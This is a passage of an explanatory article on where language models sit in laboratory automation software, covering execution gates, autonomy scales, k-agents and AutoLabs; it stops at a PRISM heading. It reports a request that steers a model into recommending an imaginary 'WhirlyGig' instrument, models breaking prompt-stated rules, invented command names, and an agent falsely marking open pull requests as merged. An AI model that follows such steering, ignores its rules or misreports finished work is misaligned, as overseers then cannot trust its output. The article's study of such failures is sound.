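# How much control to give a language model in laboratory experiment automation

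## Where can a language model sit in the software that runs an experiment?

Laboratory experiment automation means using software and machines to carry out the steps of an experiment, such as dispensing a liquid, heating a sample, taking a reading and choosing what to try next. Most of the software is ordinary code, which follows the same instructions the same way every time. Since about 2023, researchers have also connected it to large language models, programs that take a text (the prompt) and generate text in reply. The reply may be a number, a choice from a list, a whole laboratory procedure or a command to an instrument. Laboratories differ greatly in how much of the experiment depends on that reply.

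Discussions of how much control to give a model often confuse how many decisions it makes with which of those decisions a person or other software can refuse. A model can make several hundred decisions overnight, each checked by a few lines of code, or a single decision that nobody checks. To separate the two questions, one first needs to know the parts of the software and where a model can fit among them.

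### The parts, from instrument to loop

An instrument is the machine that does or measures something physical. Kitchin (2025), in *The Evolving Role of Programming and LLMs*, introduces one that is simple enough to describe in full: Claude-Light, a teaching device at Carnegie Mellon University that students operate over the internet. It consists of a coloured LED and a photometer (a light sensor). The user sets three inputs, the red, green and blue levels of the LED, written R, G and B, each a decimal number from 0 to 1. The photometer returns ten readings: eight wavelengths, one near-infrared channel and one "clear" channel. Each reading is a whole number on a 16-bit scale, so it lies between 0 and 65,535, and a measurement takes one to two seconds. (The resemblance to the name of the Claude language models is a coincidence, although a Claude model did produce most of the paper's examples.)

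The sensor is exposed to room light, so the device behaves more like a real instrument than its size suggests. With G at 0.5 and the other two colours off, Kitchin reports readings at 515 nanometres (green) of 34,212 in one example and 32,338 and 32,322 in two others. Measurement noise explains the small difference between the last two, but not the gap of about 1,900 between them and the first. Kitchin mentions daylight and office lighting as disturbances. They are the likely cause, because the red reading was also much higher in the first example (5,995 against 1,814) even though the red LED was off.

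A driver is software that turns a general command, such as "read temperature", into signals for a particular instrument. In Claude-Light, a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, does this. A program sends it a web request with values for R, G and B, and the Pi sets the LED, reads the photometer and returns the readings. The programmer doesn't need to know how the LED is wired.

A protocol is the ordered list of operations that make up an experiment, with their quantities and conditions. Chemists leave a lot out of protocols because they write them for other chemists. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026), in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, point out that a published procedure may only imply the order of additions, mention the required atmosphere several sentences too early and omit the limits of the hardware. A machine needs all of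 these details stated explicitly, and formal languages such as XDL, a machine-readable notation for chemical procedures, are designed for this. A protocol for Claude-Light can be short: set G to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and take a reading each time. Kitchin ran this protocol and fitted a straight line to the green readings, with a slope of 62,466 and an intercept of 3,110.

The orchestrator is the program that decides the order in which instruments act and passes samples and data between them. An experiment with a single LED hardly needs one. If a robot arm carries plates from a liquid handler to a plate reader, the orchestrator has to keep the arm away from the plate until the liquid handler has finished. ChemOS, which predates the current language-model systems, is a well-known example from chemistry. The orchestrator is also a natural place to keep the event log, a time-ordered record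 of requests, approvals, commands, instrument responses and results.

The steps described so far are all known in advance. In the last part, the loop, the next experiment depends on earlier results. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses at least some experiments based on earlier results, and machines carry them out. Before a series of such experiments begins, a person normally approves its campaign limits, which are the objective, methods, samples and budget.

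Claude-Light shows why a loop is worth having. Suppose the task is to bring the reading at 515 nanometres to 30,000, within 300 either way, in no more than ten measurements. Kitchin's fitted line gives the answer at once: G should be 0.43. But under the darker conditions of the later examples the same setting would give a reading of roughly 28,000, well outside the tolerance. A fixed protocol has no way to notice. A loop does:

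```
g = 0.5
repeat at most 10 times:
    reading = measure(R=0, G=g, B=0)["515nm"]
    if |reading - 30000| <= 300: stop
    g = g + (30000 - reading) / 62466
    keep g between 0 and 1
```

This procedure uses no language model. If the first reading is 32,322, the code lowers G to about 0.463, and the second reading should be at the target.

The systems that made self-driving laboratories known did not use a language model either. Kumar and colleagues describe a mobile robot chemist that in 2020 carried out 688 experiments on light-driven catalysts over eight days and found mixtures six times more active than the ones it started from. Its software used Bayesian optimisation. It fitted a statistical model to the results so far, estimated the model's uncertainty about each untried mixture, and used the predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next batch. Flex-Cat, a catalysis platform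 from 2026, ran 680 experiments in a similar way. Kumar and colleagues conclude that anyone who adds a language model should compare the result with a strong self-driving laboratory that has none, which is a much harder test than a comparison with manual work.

Conventional optimisers can also go wrong, for example when their uncertainty estimates are too low. Kitchin measured twenty random settings on Claude-Light and fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns an uncertainty with every prediction. He then used it to find the R, G and B levels that should bring the red, green and blue readings to 10,000 each. Ten test measurements at those levels averaged about 10,430 in the red, although the model's uncertainty for that channel was 84. Kitchin warns that when the uncertainty estimate is too low, a search can appear to be finished when it hasn't found the best answer.

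### Structured output and tool calls

A language model produces prose, which is a poor input for an instrument. Two techniques turn this prose into something code can act on.

The simpler option is structured output, a model reply that must fit a declared format (a schema), so that code can check it before using it. Kitchin gave a model the request "Run CLLRGB with the blue channel set to 0.3, R=0.1" and a schema with three decimal numbers named R, G and B. The model returned R = 0.1, G = 0.0 and B = 0.3, filling in the missing green value as the prompt instructed, and the program passed the three numbers to the instrument. Without the model, a programmer would have had to anticipate every way a user might write "red". How much this check catches depends on the schema. This one required decimal numbers but set no bounds on them, so a reply with R = 30 would have passed even though the instrument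 only accepts values up to 1.

A tool call is a model's request, in a fixed format, that software run a named function with given arguments. The programmer first gives the model a list of functions, each with a description and its arguments. Kitchin offered a single function, which sets the three colours and returns three readings, and put the question of what the intensity at 515 nanometres is when G is 0.5. The exchange then went as follows:

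1. The program sent the question and the function description to the model.
2. The model replied with the function's name and the argument G = 0.5.
3. The program looked up the function, ran it and got back the readings 1,814, 32,338 and 787.
4. The program sent those readings to the model.
5. The model answered in prose that the intensity was 32,338.

The third step is the most important. The model outputs text that names a function, and the program controls what happens next, so the model never operates the instrument directly. Most programs just run the function, but a program can also check the arguments first, hold the request until someone has reviewed it, or reject it.

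### Four arrangements on one instrument

With these techniques one can put a model into the Claude-Light task in four quite different ways.

In the first arrangement, the subroutine, fixed code calls the model for one defined task and then continues its own sequence. Here the task is to understand what the user wants:

```
spec = model("Get green to thirty thousand, within one percent",
             format = {target: integer, tolerance: integer})
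if spec.target is outside 0..65535: refuse
run the loop above with spec.target and spec.tolerance
```

The model turns a sentence into two numbers and then plays no further part in the experiment. It could also do a single task inside the loop. For instance, Claude-Light has a camera, so after each reading the code could send the model a picture and ask whether the room lights are on. That would mean up to ten calls instead of one, but the model would still be a subroutine, because the code decides when to call it and what to do with the reply.

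A branch selector works differently. Code fixes the possible next steps and the model picks among them:

```
g = 0.5
repeat at most 10 times:
    reading = measure(R=0, G=g, B=0)["515nm"]
    choice = model(reading, target = 30000,
                   options = [raise, lower, repeat, stop])
    raise:  g = g + 0.01
    lower:  g = g - 0.01
    repeat: leave g as it is
    stop:   end the run
```

Starting from a reading of 32,322, a sensible model would choose "lower" four times and reach about 29,800, which is close enough. This is slower than the arithmetic in the conventional loop, but even a model that gets every choice wrong cannot move the green level by more than 0.1 at a time, because the programmer set the step size. The model does control when the run ends, and it may stop on a bad reading. One extra line of code could remove that control.

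The procedure writer produces a protocol or program that then runs without the model:

```
program = model("Write a program that brings the 515 nm reading to 30000",
                context = instrument documentation)
a person or a test examines the program; end here if it fails
run(program)
```

When Kitchin left out the documentation in the second line, the model wrote a tidy script that used the commands `set_green()` and `measure_output()`, neither of which exists. The Claude-Light software was newer than the model's training data, so the model made up plausible names. Once the prompt included a two-line example of the real commands, the model wrote a correct script for the five-point sweep, which Kitchin read before running.

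In the fourth arrangement, the action selector, the model repeatedly reads results and chooses the next action during the run:

```
history = ["Bring the 515 nm reading to 30000, within 300"]
repeat at most 10 times:
    action = model(history, tools = [measure(R, G, B), finish(answer)])
    if action is finish: stop
    if the gate accepts action: result = run(action)
    else: result = "refused"
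    add action and result to history
```

This is Kitchin's tool-call exchange, repeated until the model calls `finish`. People usually call such a program an agent. The model may jump from one green level to another, switch on the red LED to see what happens, measure the same setting twice or declare success too early. The gate in the fifth line is an execution gate, which is ordinary code between the model and the instrument that accepts or refuses each requested action. The program would still run without it.

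Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has a similar, full-sized system called TEM Agent, which connects a commercial language model to an electron microscope. According to The News International's *AI electron microscope*, the model can choose only from approved actions, such as changing the magnification, focusing or tilting the sample, which it combines into longer workflows. The laboratory had already written the code for the individual actions, and the model decides their order.

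### Why the four do not form a ladder

These arrangements can't all be ranked by how much control the model has. The subroutine has the least and the action selector the most, but the two in between have different kinds of control. A procedure writer can put anything into its program that the programming language and the driver permit, although the model can't change anything once the program starts. A branch selector chooses from only four words but keeps choosing until the end of the run. It helps to consider separately when the model decides, how many options it has, and who can refuse its choice.

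| Arrangement | When the model decides | Options at each decision | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subroutine | Whenever the code calls it, before or during the run | Any reply that fits the declared format | Code that checks the reply before using it |
| Branch selector | During the run, at each fork | A short list written by the programmer | Code that blocks a listed step; all other steps are already impossible |
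| Procedure writer | Before the run | Any program the language and driver permit | A person, a test or a simulator, for the program as a whole |
| Action selector | During the run, after each result | Any listed tool with any arguments | A gate or a person, for each action; otherwise nobody |

A run can adapt to changing conditions without the model's involvement. If a procedure writer produces the conventional loop from the beginning of this section, its program will respond to every reading and cope with a change in the room lighting without any further decisions from the model. Some manufacturers' software distinguishes between what an AI agent can set before a run and what it can change during one. MBF Bioscience, whose ScanImage program controls laser-scanning microscopes, is testing an interface for AI agents that validates the full configuration before the microscope is ready to record,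 and then allows changes to a deliberately short list of parameters during the run.

The number of decisions a model makes, or of options it has, is a poor guide to how much a bad decision can change the settings. Suppose a subroutine returns values for R, G and B to two decimal places. It makes one decision, out of 1,030,301 possible settings. The branch selector makes up to ten decisions with four options each, which allows at most 1,048,576 sequences. The two totals are almost the same, but the subroutine's single reply can turn all three colours to full brightness, while the selector's ten choices can only make small changes to the green.

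Whether a command can be refused depends much more on what the laboratory builds around the model than on the arrangement. The same action selector can run with a gate, with a technician who approves each command, with both, or with neither. A list of approved actions excludes actions its writers considered dangerous, but a permitted action can still be the wrong one. The News International reports that when the Berkeley researchers wanted a three-dimensional image, which requires pictures of the sample at many angles, the model's first attempt changed the direction of the scan and left the sample where it was. This attempt stayed within the approved list. The researchers explained the difference and the work went on.

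Real systems also mix the arrangements, sometimes within an hour. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes tests in which Claude first acted as an action selector, adjusting a laser step by step while watching the beam through a camera. Then, as a procedure writer, it produced a script that aligned the laser with no model involved. A single label for the whole system would not cover both roles, so it makes more sense to ask the three questions about each decision.

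### What two autonomy scales leave out

Researchers more often describe such systems by their level of autonomy. Several scales exist, and two recent ones from chemistry illustrate the difficulty.

Kumar and colleagues use five operational levels. At L1 the system advises and a human carries out every action. At L2 it can call software and databases but has no physical equipment. At L3 machine-generated procedures control equipment while a human authorises key steps or resolves exceptions. At L4 the system selects and executes experiments within a predefined safe domain, using automated measurements. At L5 it can also reformulate its plans, recover from failures and pursue objectives in several stages with minimal human intervention. The levels are sensibly meant to stop people from treating a laboratory as autonomous just because it has a chat interface.

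The levels do not distinguish between very different ways of running Claude-Light. The conventional loop, which has no language model, reaches L4 because it selects and executes experiments within fixed bounds. Each of the four arrangements also reaches L4 if nobody has to approve anything, provided that the procedure writer's program contains a loop. The levels describe the system as a whole, so they do not specify which component chose the experiment or what keeps the system inside its "safe domain". A sentence in the prompt and code that rejects commands would both seem to qualify, though they are very different protections. Kumar and colleagues recognize that components matter, and elsewhere in the same review they call language models less suitable as direct controllers of safety-critical quantities. But a reader who knows only the level cannot tell whether a model has that job.

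Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, take another approach. They classify a system by the outermost feedback loop that it can reliably close without a mandatory human step. There are three loops, one inside the other. In the computational loop, evidence from tools changes a scientific decision, such as which molecule to try. In the physical loop, the agent also designs or adapts a real experiment, runs it and uses what comes back. In the scientific loop, it goes on to choose new research questions from the evidence it has gathered. For a single piece of work the level is

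```
L = 1 + C_comp + C_phys + C_sci
```

where each C is 1 if the agent completes that loop with no mandatory human gate inside it, and 0 otherwise. A mandatory gate is an intervention without which the ordinary workflow cannot continue. Monitoring does not count as one, nor does an emergency stop, a later inspection or the setting of initial constraints. Required approval of a protocol before the instruments start does count.

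This definition is much more precise. Using it, Li and colleagues place Coscientist, a GPT-4 system that planned and ran chemical reactions, at L3. AutoLabs turns written instructions into files for a liquid-handling robot and corrects its own mistakes. They place it at L2 because a human has to verify the files before the robot moves. They find no system at L4.

A formula that counts only human gates does not account for actions rejected by code. On Claude-Light, an action selector behind code that rejects any green level above 0.6 and one free to use the whole range both reach L3, because neither needs a human. The formula also leaves out timing, so a model that wrote its program in advance can reach the same level as one that picks every setting live. Li and colleagues offer supplements that do not change the level, including the number of mandatory gates divided by the number of consequential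 decisions, and a separate ceiling on the rate of unsafe or invalid runs. They also recommend that laboratories record allowed tools, approval gates and abort conditions in a "governance contract", which does not change the level either.

A level number means little unless the scale is named, because papers define the levels differently. L3 means that a human authorises key steps on the scale of Kumar and colleagues, but that no human has to on the scale of Li and colleagues. AutoLabs is L2 on Li and colleagues' scale but would seem to fit L3 on Kumar and colleagues'. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses a third scale, from 0 to 5 by degree of human intervention. Its level 3 covers closed-loop experiments within a predefined question, which is roughly L4 on Kumar and colleagues' scale.

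### A common driver: the Model Hardware Standard

All four arrangements depend on drivers, and most laboratory devices come with their own programming interface. The Model Hardware Standard, which began as a collaboration between Anthropic and the HHMI Janelia Research Campus, a biological research institute, is meant to give AI agents one kind of driver for all of them. Each driver offers simple "read" commands (get the temperature) and "write" commands (set the temperature). Users can add facts missing from the code, such as the weight of a robot arm, in plain language, and the driver then generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* explains that the limits for a heavy robot arm could cover speeds and angles. An agent can control the device through the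 Model Context Protocol (a general standard for connecting models to tools, which TEM Agent also uses), through typed commands on a command line, or through code files that chain driver commands together and run without the model reasoning at each step. A laboratory can therefore use the standard with either an action selector or a procedure writer. The standard works with any model and with any device that has a programmable interface. Anthropic opened it in August 2026 as a research preview with a waiting list, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard*, reported that only a handful of companies had access. Early partners have tried it on protein assays, microscopes and lasers, and MBF Bioscience's ScanImage interface, which has not yet been released, is a driver for this standard. Anthropic says it will make the standard open source after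 further work with its partners, but its announcement gives no date.

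## What changes when fixed code calls the model for one defined task?

When the model is a subroutine, its reply goes back to the code that called it. Any mistake therefore enters the program at one known point, where the code can check for it before sending anything to the driver. Which mistakes the check catches depends on how the programmer wrote it.

### One call, step by step

Suppose Claude-Light accepts written instructions for one colour at a time. A small schema for the model's reply could look like this:

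```
channel: one of "red", "green", "blue"
value:   number
unit:    one of "fraction", "percent"
unclear: true or false
```

The instrument only takes fractions from 0 to 1, but people often write percentages, so the model returns the unit and the code converts the value. The last field lets the model respond when an instruction doesn't fit the other three. Kitchin's schema had no such field, and the model filled in missing values as 0.0, so the program could not distinguish a user who wanted no green from one who forgot to mention it.

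The code around the call does the rest:

```
repeat at most 3 times:
    reply = model(instruction + instrument notes + last error,
                  format = schema)
    if reply does not fit the schema: note the error, try again
    if reply.unclear: stop and ask the user
    level = reply.value / 100 if reply.unit is "percent"
            otherwise reply.value
    if level is outside 0..1: note the error, try again
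    measure with reply.channel at level, record the reading, end
report the last error to the user
```

The code first assembles the input from the instruction, a short description of the instrument and, on a later attempt, the reason it rejected the previous reply. It sends this text along with the schema. When the reply comes back, the code checks the type of each field, converts the unit and checks the range, and only then does the driver receive a number. (Schemas can also authorise whole workflows, but this one covers a single reply.)

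If the instruction is "Set green to 45 percent" and the model returns 45 with the unit "fraction", all the types are correct but the level is 45, outside the allowed range of 0 to 1, so the code rejects the reply and asks again. If the model instead returns 0.45 with the unit "percent", the level is 0.0045, which is within the range, and the instrument takes a reading with the green LED practically off. A retry can also let a wrong value through, because a model told that the level must be between 0 and 1 may simply return 1. For this reason, it is worth keeping rejected replies in the event log.

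A reply can be valid in every field and still be scientifically wrong. If the instruction is "Set green to the level that gives half the full reading", a model could easily return the fraction 0.5. But the sensor also picks up room light, so the line Kitchin fitted gives a reading of 3,110 with the LED off and about 65,600 with green fully on. Half the full reading is about 32,800, which requires a green level of roughly 0.475. At 0.5 the reading would be about 34,300, some 5 percent too high. No check on the reply can catch this error, because 0.5 is a valid setting.

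The programmer can deal with this in two ways. After the measurement, the code can compare the reading with what the user wanted. Alternatively, the schema can have the model return only the target, "half of the full reading", and the code can calculate the level from the fitted line. The second way is usually better because the model only has to interpret the user's sentence, and the code does the arithmetic more reliably.

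A list of permitted answers is a tighter check than a range. Kitchin had a model recommend one of the four instruments in the Claude-Light library. To show how a user could subvert this, Kitchin then used a request that told the model to prefer an imaginary instrument called a WhirlyGig, and the model recommended it. A schema listing the four real names would have let the code reject that reply, but not a recommendation of the wrong real instrument.

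### A branch selector for quantum processors

A branch selector uses the model's reply to choose the next step. *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a full-scale example, k-agents, which researchers in Oxford and Toronto built to calibrate a superconducting quantum processor. The processor holds information in qubits, small circuits cooled to about 0.015 degrees above absolute zero and controlled with microwave pulses. Each qubit needs its own pulse frequency, strength and shape, and the right values drift. To correct the settings, a scientist runs a standard experiment, looks at the plot, adjusts a setting and repeats. Scripts can do parts of this, but it is hard to program a reliable test of whether a result is good.

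The laboratory's control software already had more than 40 built-in experiments, and the team made 17 of them available to k-agents. Each experiment is a block of Python code that includes a description of the experiment and its arguments, and instructions for reading its plot. These instructions can include example images of a good and a failed result. Procedures with several experiments are short text documents with headings for background, steps and results. The document for a single qubit lists three steps, which calibrate the frequency, the amplitude and a correction to the pulse shape known as DRAG. Cao and colleagues compare this setup work to writing a laboratory manual for a new PhD student. They concede that such well-organized documents and code may not always exist and could take considerable effort to produce.

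In roughly two calls, a language model turns the procedure into a state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by rules. *Agents for self-driving laboratories applied to quantum computing* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same work, includes the prompts. In the first call, the model extracts the individual experiments and drops everything about what happens next. For example, it cuts the second sentence from "Run experiment A with frequency=10. If failed, retry 3 times." The software then numbers the stages and adds two end states, COMPLETE and FAILED. In the second call, the model returns to the original document and gives each stage a rule, in ordinary English, for choosing the next one.

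K-agents gives the model more control than the branch selector on Claude-Light, where a programmer wrote the branches in code. In k-agents, a person writes a document, and the model converts it into branches before choosing among them.

When the run reaches a stage, the software has to find the experiment that its instruction refers to. It turns the instruction into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the vectors of sample instructions for each experiment. An experiment's score is

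```
S = max over i of (E_I · E_i)
```

where E_I is the vector of the instruction and E_i that of the i-th sample. For each of the three experiments with the highest scores, the model judges whether the experiment fits and, if so, drafts a line of code that calls it. If none fits, the software tries more experiments. A further call settles on the final code, which the software runs.

The result then determines the next state. The preprint gives the example of a Ramsey experiment, which measures a qubit's frequency from an oscillation. Ordinary code fitted a curve and reported 3.562 oscillations, an amplitude of 0.599 and an oscillation frequency of 0.102 megahertz, where 0.100 was expected. A model that can read images reported a clear, regular pattern in the plot, with an amplitude of about 0.8. The summary of the two reports used the fitted amplitude and listed 3.562 oscillations as acceptable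 because it was more than 3 and fewer than 10. The model chose COMPLETE based on this summary and the rule for the stage. In another run, the first Ramsey experiment collected too few oscillations, and the model repeated it with a longer measuring time before going on.

Much of this decision needs no language model. Code can compare 3.562 with 3 and 10 without misreading the amplitude. The model is more useful where a curve fit returns a seemingly reliable answer from data that don't support one. The team tested this on artificial plots from four kinds of experiment, with 100 good and 100 failed examples of each. In the DRAG plots, the fit always found a crossing point between two lines, even when the data were too noisy to trust. Example images made the model's judgements significantly more accurate, and adding the fit report helped in some cases. The team deliberately made plots on which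 fits do badly, so the test doesn't show how often a laboratory would need the model on ordinary data.

In k-agents, the model chooses the next state and can also change the numbers in the next stage, as it did with the measuring time. The limit on retries is a sentence in the prompt, so it only holds if the model follows it, whereas a counter in the code would end the loop whatever the model replied. A person who wants to intervene can only terminate the whole program. Each transition can also go wrong, so an error becomes more likely as the run gets longer.

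### What the comparison with experts measured

The published paper claims that k-agents matches expert scientists at quantum calibration. Several measurements stand behind this, and they are of different kinds.

| Task | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turn instructions into code | 80 instructions, 17 experiments to choose from | 97% correct with the GPT-4o model |
| Recalibrate one qubit | The team first moved the settings away from their best values | Acceptable settings; a printed benchmarking example gives an error of 0.00131 per gate |
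| Find settings for a two-qubit gate | 3 hours, at most 100 experiments and 20 frequencies | A working pair: 4,726 megahertz, amplitude 0.3049 |
| Prepare and measure an entangled state of three qubits | A written instruction, using the earlier calibrations | The system ran the experiment and reported how close the state came to the ideal |

Like the range check on Claude-Light, the test behind the 97% figure could pass code with the wrong values. It checked only whether the code called the right experiment in a valid format. One instruction specifies an amplitude of 0.3, and a translation that set it to 3 would have counted as correct.

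The search for the two-qubit gate is the most impressive result, because a scientist normally does it by trial and error. Two model-based components read the history of earlier attempts and proposed the next frequency and amplitude, so this part of k-agents is closer to an action selector inside a fixed sequence. In the preprint's example, the first proposal, 4,858 megahertz, failed because it was too close to the qubits' frequencies, and the second, 4,800 megahertz, worked. The three hours of model calls cost less than five dollars. The team also spent about 12 hours scanning the whole range of settings to map the good regions. Because the scan measured everything and the search needed only one good point, comparing their times doesn't show that the system was four times faster than the alternative.

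Cao and colleagues describe no direct comparison in which scientists and k-agents calibrated the same qubits from the same starting settings. Their table of gate fidelities, which run from 99.861 to 99.993 percent for the three qubits, doesn't separate what a person achieved from what the system achieved. They say the models take longer than people to inspect a plot but write code faster, and they call the overall efficiency "comparable" without giving times for the people. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the system found working settings by itself on three neighbouring qubits of a 16-qubit chip. *Vibe Calibration* (2026) describes a language agent that combines stored skills to bring a much larger processor, with 112 qubits, into operation.

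Mistakes on quantum processors are also relatively easy to recover from. Cao and colleagues judge the risk of serious damage from their system's code to be very low, and they can let the system retry a failed step. In a chemistry laboratory, by contrast, taking a wrong branch in the procedure may use up the only sample.

### A script or a model as coordinator

An example from general software, outside the laboratory, helps show when to let code make such decisions. In *Building an internal agent*, Will Larson describes a tool at Imprint, a company that runs credit card programmes for other brands. Its engineers post pull requests (proposed changes to the code) in a chat channel for colleagues to review. Larson wanted the finished ones marked, and gave the job to a model with tools. The prompt was to read the last ten messages, look up the status of each pull request and add a "merged" symbol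 to those that were merged or closed.

This mostly worked, but the model sometimes marked pull requests that were still open. Colleagues then ignored those requests, and nobody could rely on the symbol any more. Larson doesn't say how often this happened, but even a few false marks would have been enough to cause the problem, because the symbol was only useful if people could trust it without checking.

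The team then added a setting for whether the model (`coordinator: llm`, still the default) or a Python script (`coordinator: script`) decides which tools to call and in what order. The script can use the same tools and call a model for a particular task, so the second option is the subroutine arrangement. Larson says some problems are simpler, cheaper and faster to solve with ordinary software. His team still starts every workflow with the model and rewrites it as a script if it proves too unreliable or too slow. A coding model usually gets the rewrite right on the first attempt, and engineers review the script like any other code.

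The script now sets the order of the steps, but it has the same permissions the model had, so no action becomes impossible. A model that the script calls can also have full access to the tools.

This is one engineer's experience, without a measured comparison, and Larson's introduction to the series, *Building internal agents*, presents it as lessons learned, not best practice. Larson also says there that it is hard to show the need for a script in a simple example, because a model copes with most invented ones. Demonstrations can therefore be misleading, and the false marks turned up only in daily use.

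### Cases the programmer did not foresee

The main weakness of fixed code is that it only handles the cases its author thought of. Kitchin mentions that at some times of day background light saturates some of Claude-Light's colour channels. Suppose this happens to the green channel while the conventional loop is adjusting the green LED to reach a reading of 30,000. The reading stays at 65,535. A person would close the blind, but the code turns the LED down to zero and keeps measuring until it has used its ten attempts.

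A model inside fixed code doesn't necessarily help, because it receives only the data the code sends. If the loop sends only the green reading, the model can't detect that the sun is shining on the sensor. Sean Goedecke, writing about software in general, points out that a fixed pipeline must have all the necessary data before it calls the model, while an agent can fetch missing data as it works. He thinks agents can therefore handle much harder tasks, though they are less predictable.

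The usual reply is that fixed code doesn't have to solve unusual cases if it passes them on. In the schema above, the `unclear` field sends an instruction back to the user. The loop could stop and call a technician at any reading of 65,535, or it could hand the problem to an action selector that has the camera and permission to take a few extra readings. Imprint has since built something similar. In later posts, Larson (2026) describes a `distress` tool that the company's agents use to flag problems for triage, and a system for configuration values in which an agent may propose a change but a person has to approve it.

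Handing cases over has drawbacks. A technician may not be there overnight, and a flexible component brings back some of the unpredictability that the fixed code was meant to avoid. Handing a case over also works only if the code or the model recognises that it is unusual. A saturated sensor is easy to recognise once someone has thought to check for it. But the green level of 0.5 in the half-reading example would pass the schema and the range check, the model would not set the `unclear` field, and the experiment would carry on with a reading 5 percent too high.

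## What changes when the model writes the procedure and ordinary code runs it?

The model finishes writing the procedure before the run starts, so the laboratory can check, simulate and correct it before using any samples. During the run, the model can't make new mistakes, but it also can't help if something unexpected happens. The result therefore depends on how many of the model's errors the laboratory finds beforehand and how well the procedure handles conditions nobody anticipated.

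### From goal to run

In the fullest version of this arrangement, a person states the goal, the model drafts a procedure, ordinary code checks it, a simulator runs it, a person reviews it, and the instruments carry it out without the model.

Suppose a model writes the Claude-Light loop that should bring the green reading to 30,000, but gets one sign wrong, so the program subtracts the correction instead of adding it. An automated check misses the error, because the commands all exist and the program keeps the green level between 0 and 1. A simulator exposes it at once, even one as simple as the straight line Kitchin fitted to his readings. In the simulation, the program starts with the green level at 0.5 and a reading of about 34,300, raises the level when it should lower it, and has the LED at full brightness by the fifth measurement.

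A program that just sets green to 0.43 and stops would pass in the same simulator. That setting misses the target in a darker room, but the simulation would not show this because the fitted line does not account for changes in room light.

| Stage | Errors it can catch | An error that can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal | Missing amounts or conditions, if someone asks about them | A detail the user thinks is obvious |
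| Checks by code | Commands that don't exist, missing fields, values out of range | A permitted value that is wrong |
| Simulation | Steps in an impossible order, collisions, loops that never settle | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Human review | A procedure that answers the wrong question | A small omission in a long list of steps |
| Execution | Faults for which the procedure contains a test | All other faults |

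A model can also review its own draft before anyone else sees it. AutoLabs provides the most detailed measurements of how much this helps.

### AutoLabs: a model that checks its own draft

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built AutoLabs for the Big Kahuna, a workstation that dispenses, heats and stirs chemicals in small vials. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor model that talks to the user and passes work to five sub-agents, each with its own instructions. One clarifies the request, one calculates amounts using four Python functions, one assigns chemicals to vials, one adds heating, stirring and waiting times, and one puts the steps into the required order and format. Panapitiya told R&D World that the first version had a single agent, and the team divided the work because the model lost track of its instructions as conversations grew longer.

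The model writes short steps, such as adding a chemical or setting a temperature, and ordinary code does most of the translation into the robot's control file. Panapitiya and colleagues found this more reliable than having a model write the file. However, the robot's limits are mostly stated in the prompt, and they acknowledge that this does not guarantee compliance. This makes the human check before the run more important.

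They tested 20 configurations, ten times each, on five experiments. The easiest was a set of eight calibration samples, and the hardest was a reaction with six different reaction times and two plates of vials. The configurations differed in whether they used one agent or several, whether they had the calculation functions, how they checked their work, and whether they ran on GPT-4o or o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers. Newer models have since replaced both. No person took part in these tests, and whenever the model asked a question, software told it to use its best judgement.

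An expert had written a reference procedure for each experiment, with between 6 and 21 steps. The first score, F1, combines the share of the model's steps that appear in the reference with the share of the reference steps that the model produced, and a perfect procedure scores 1. The second measures errors in the amount of each chemical in each vial:

```
nRMSE = sqrt(average of (generated amount - reference amount)²)
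        / (largest reference amount - smallest reference amount)
```

The choice of model mattered most. With o3-mini throughout, the error in the amounts fell by 75 percent for a single agent and by 83 percent for several agents. One task shows why. The user wants 500-microlitre electrolyte samples with up to 1 percent of an additive, which the robot dispenses from a 1 percent stock solution. A sample with 0.2 percent needs 1 microlitre of additive, which takes 100 microlitres of stock. GPT-4o treated the stock as pure additive, so the robot would add 1 microlitre of stock, a volume that no range check would flag, and the sample would contain a hundredth of the intended additive.

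The calculation functions didn't always prevent such errors. One function calculates a solution's concentration from its name. For a 28 percent ammonia solution, the agent passed the function only "ammonia", and it returned a wrong concentration.

In their preprint, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of self-check. In the guided kind, the model reviews the draft several times, each time with one specific question, such as whether the units are consistent or the delays are long enough. In the unguided kind, it looks for any mistake, in up to five rounds. Guided checks mainly improved the steps, while unguided checks mainly improved the amounts. The unguided checks cut the error in the amounts by 37 percent for the single GPT-4o agent and by more than half for the other configurations. But they always ran on o3-mini, so part of this gain probably comes from having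 a stronger model review the draft. Neither kind of check reliably enforced the rules. The configurations that used o3-mini throughout kept splitting the water into several additions, although both the prompt and the guided checks prohibited this. The extra additions wasted time but didn't change the contents of the vials.

The team also tried retrieval, adding the procedures of three similar earlier experiments to the first sub-agent's prompt. In one configuration, the F1 scores for the four harder experiments rose by 4 to 12 percent. R&D World reports that retrieval made the results worse in another configuration of the published study, which the team attributes to irrelevant or conflicting instructions in the retrieved text.

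Human help also had mixed effects. Three data scientists and software engineers answered the model's questions but were not supposed to correct its mistakes. On the simple and moderately difficult experiments, the resulting procedures were less accurate than when the model used its own judgement. A systems engineer who knew the robot well improved the scores on most experiments, but overlooked a missing stirring command in the third experiment, caps and stirring rates assigned to the wrong plates in the fourth, and a superfluous delay in the fifth. Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that such settings are easy to miss when an expert is concentrating on the chemicals. They prefer to have the expert check the design and software check the details.

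There is less evidence from the physical equipment. According to R&D World, the robot fully executed two of the five experiments, and its software loaded the files for the first four every time but had occasional problems with the fifth. A file that loads may still contain the wrong amounts, so the main evidence for the other three experiments is the comparison with the expert's text.

### PRISM: rehearsing the procedure in a simulator

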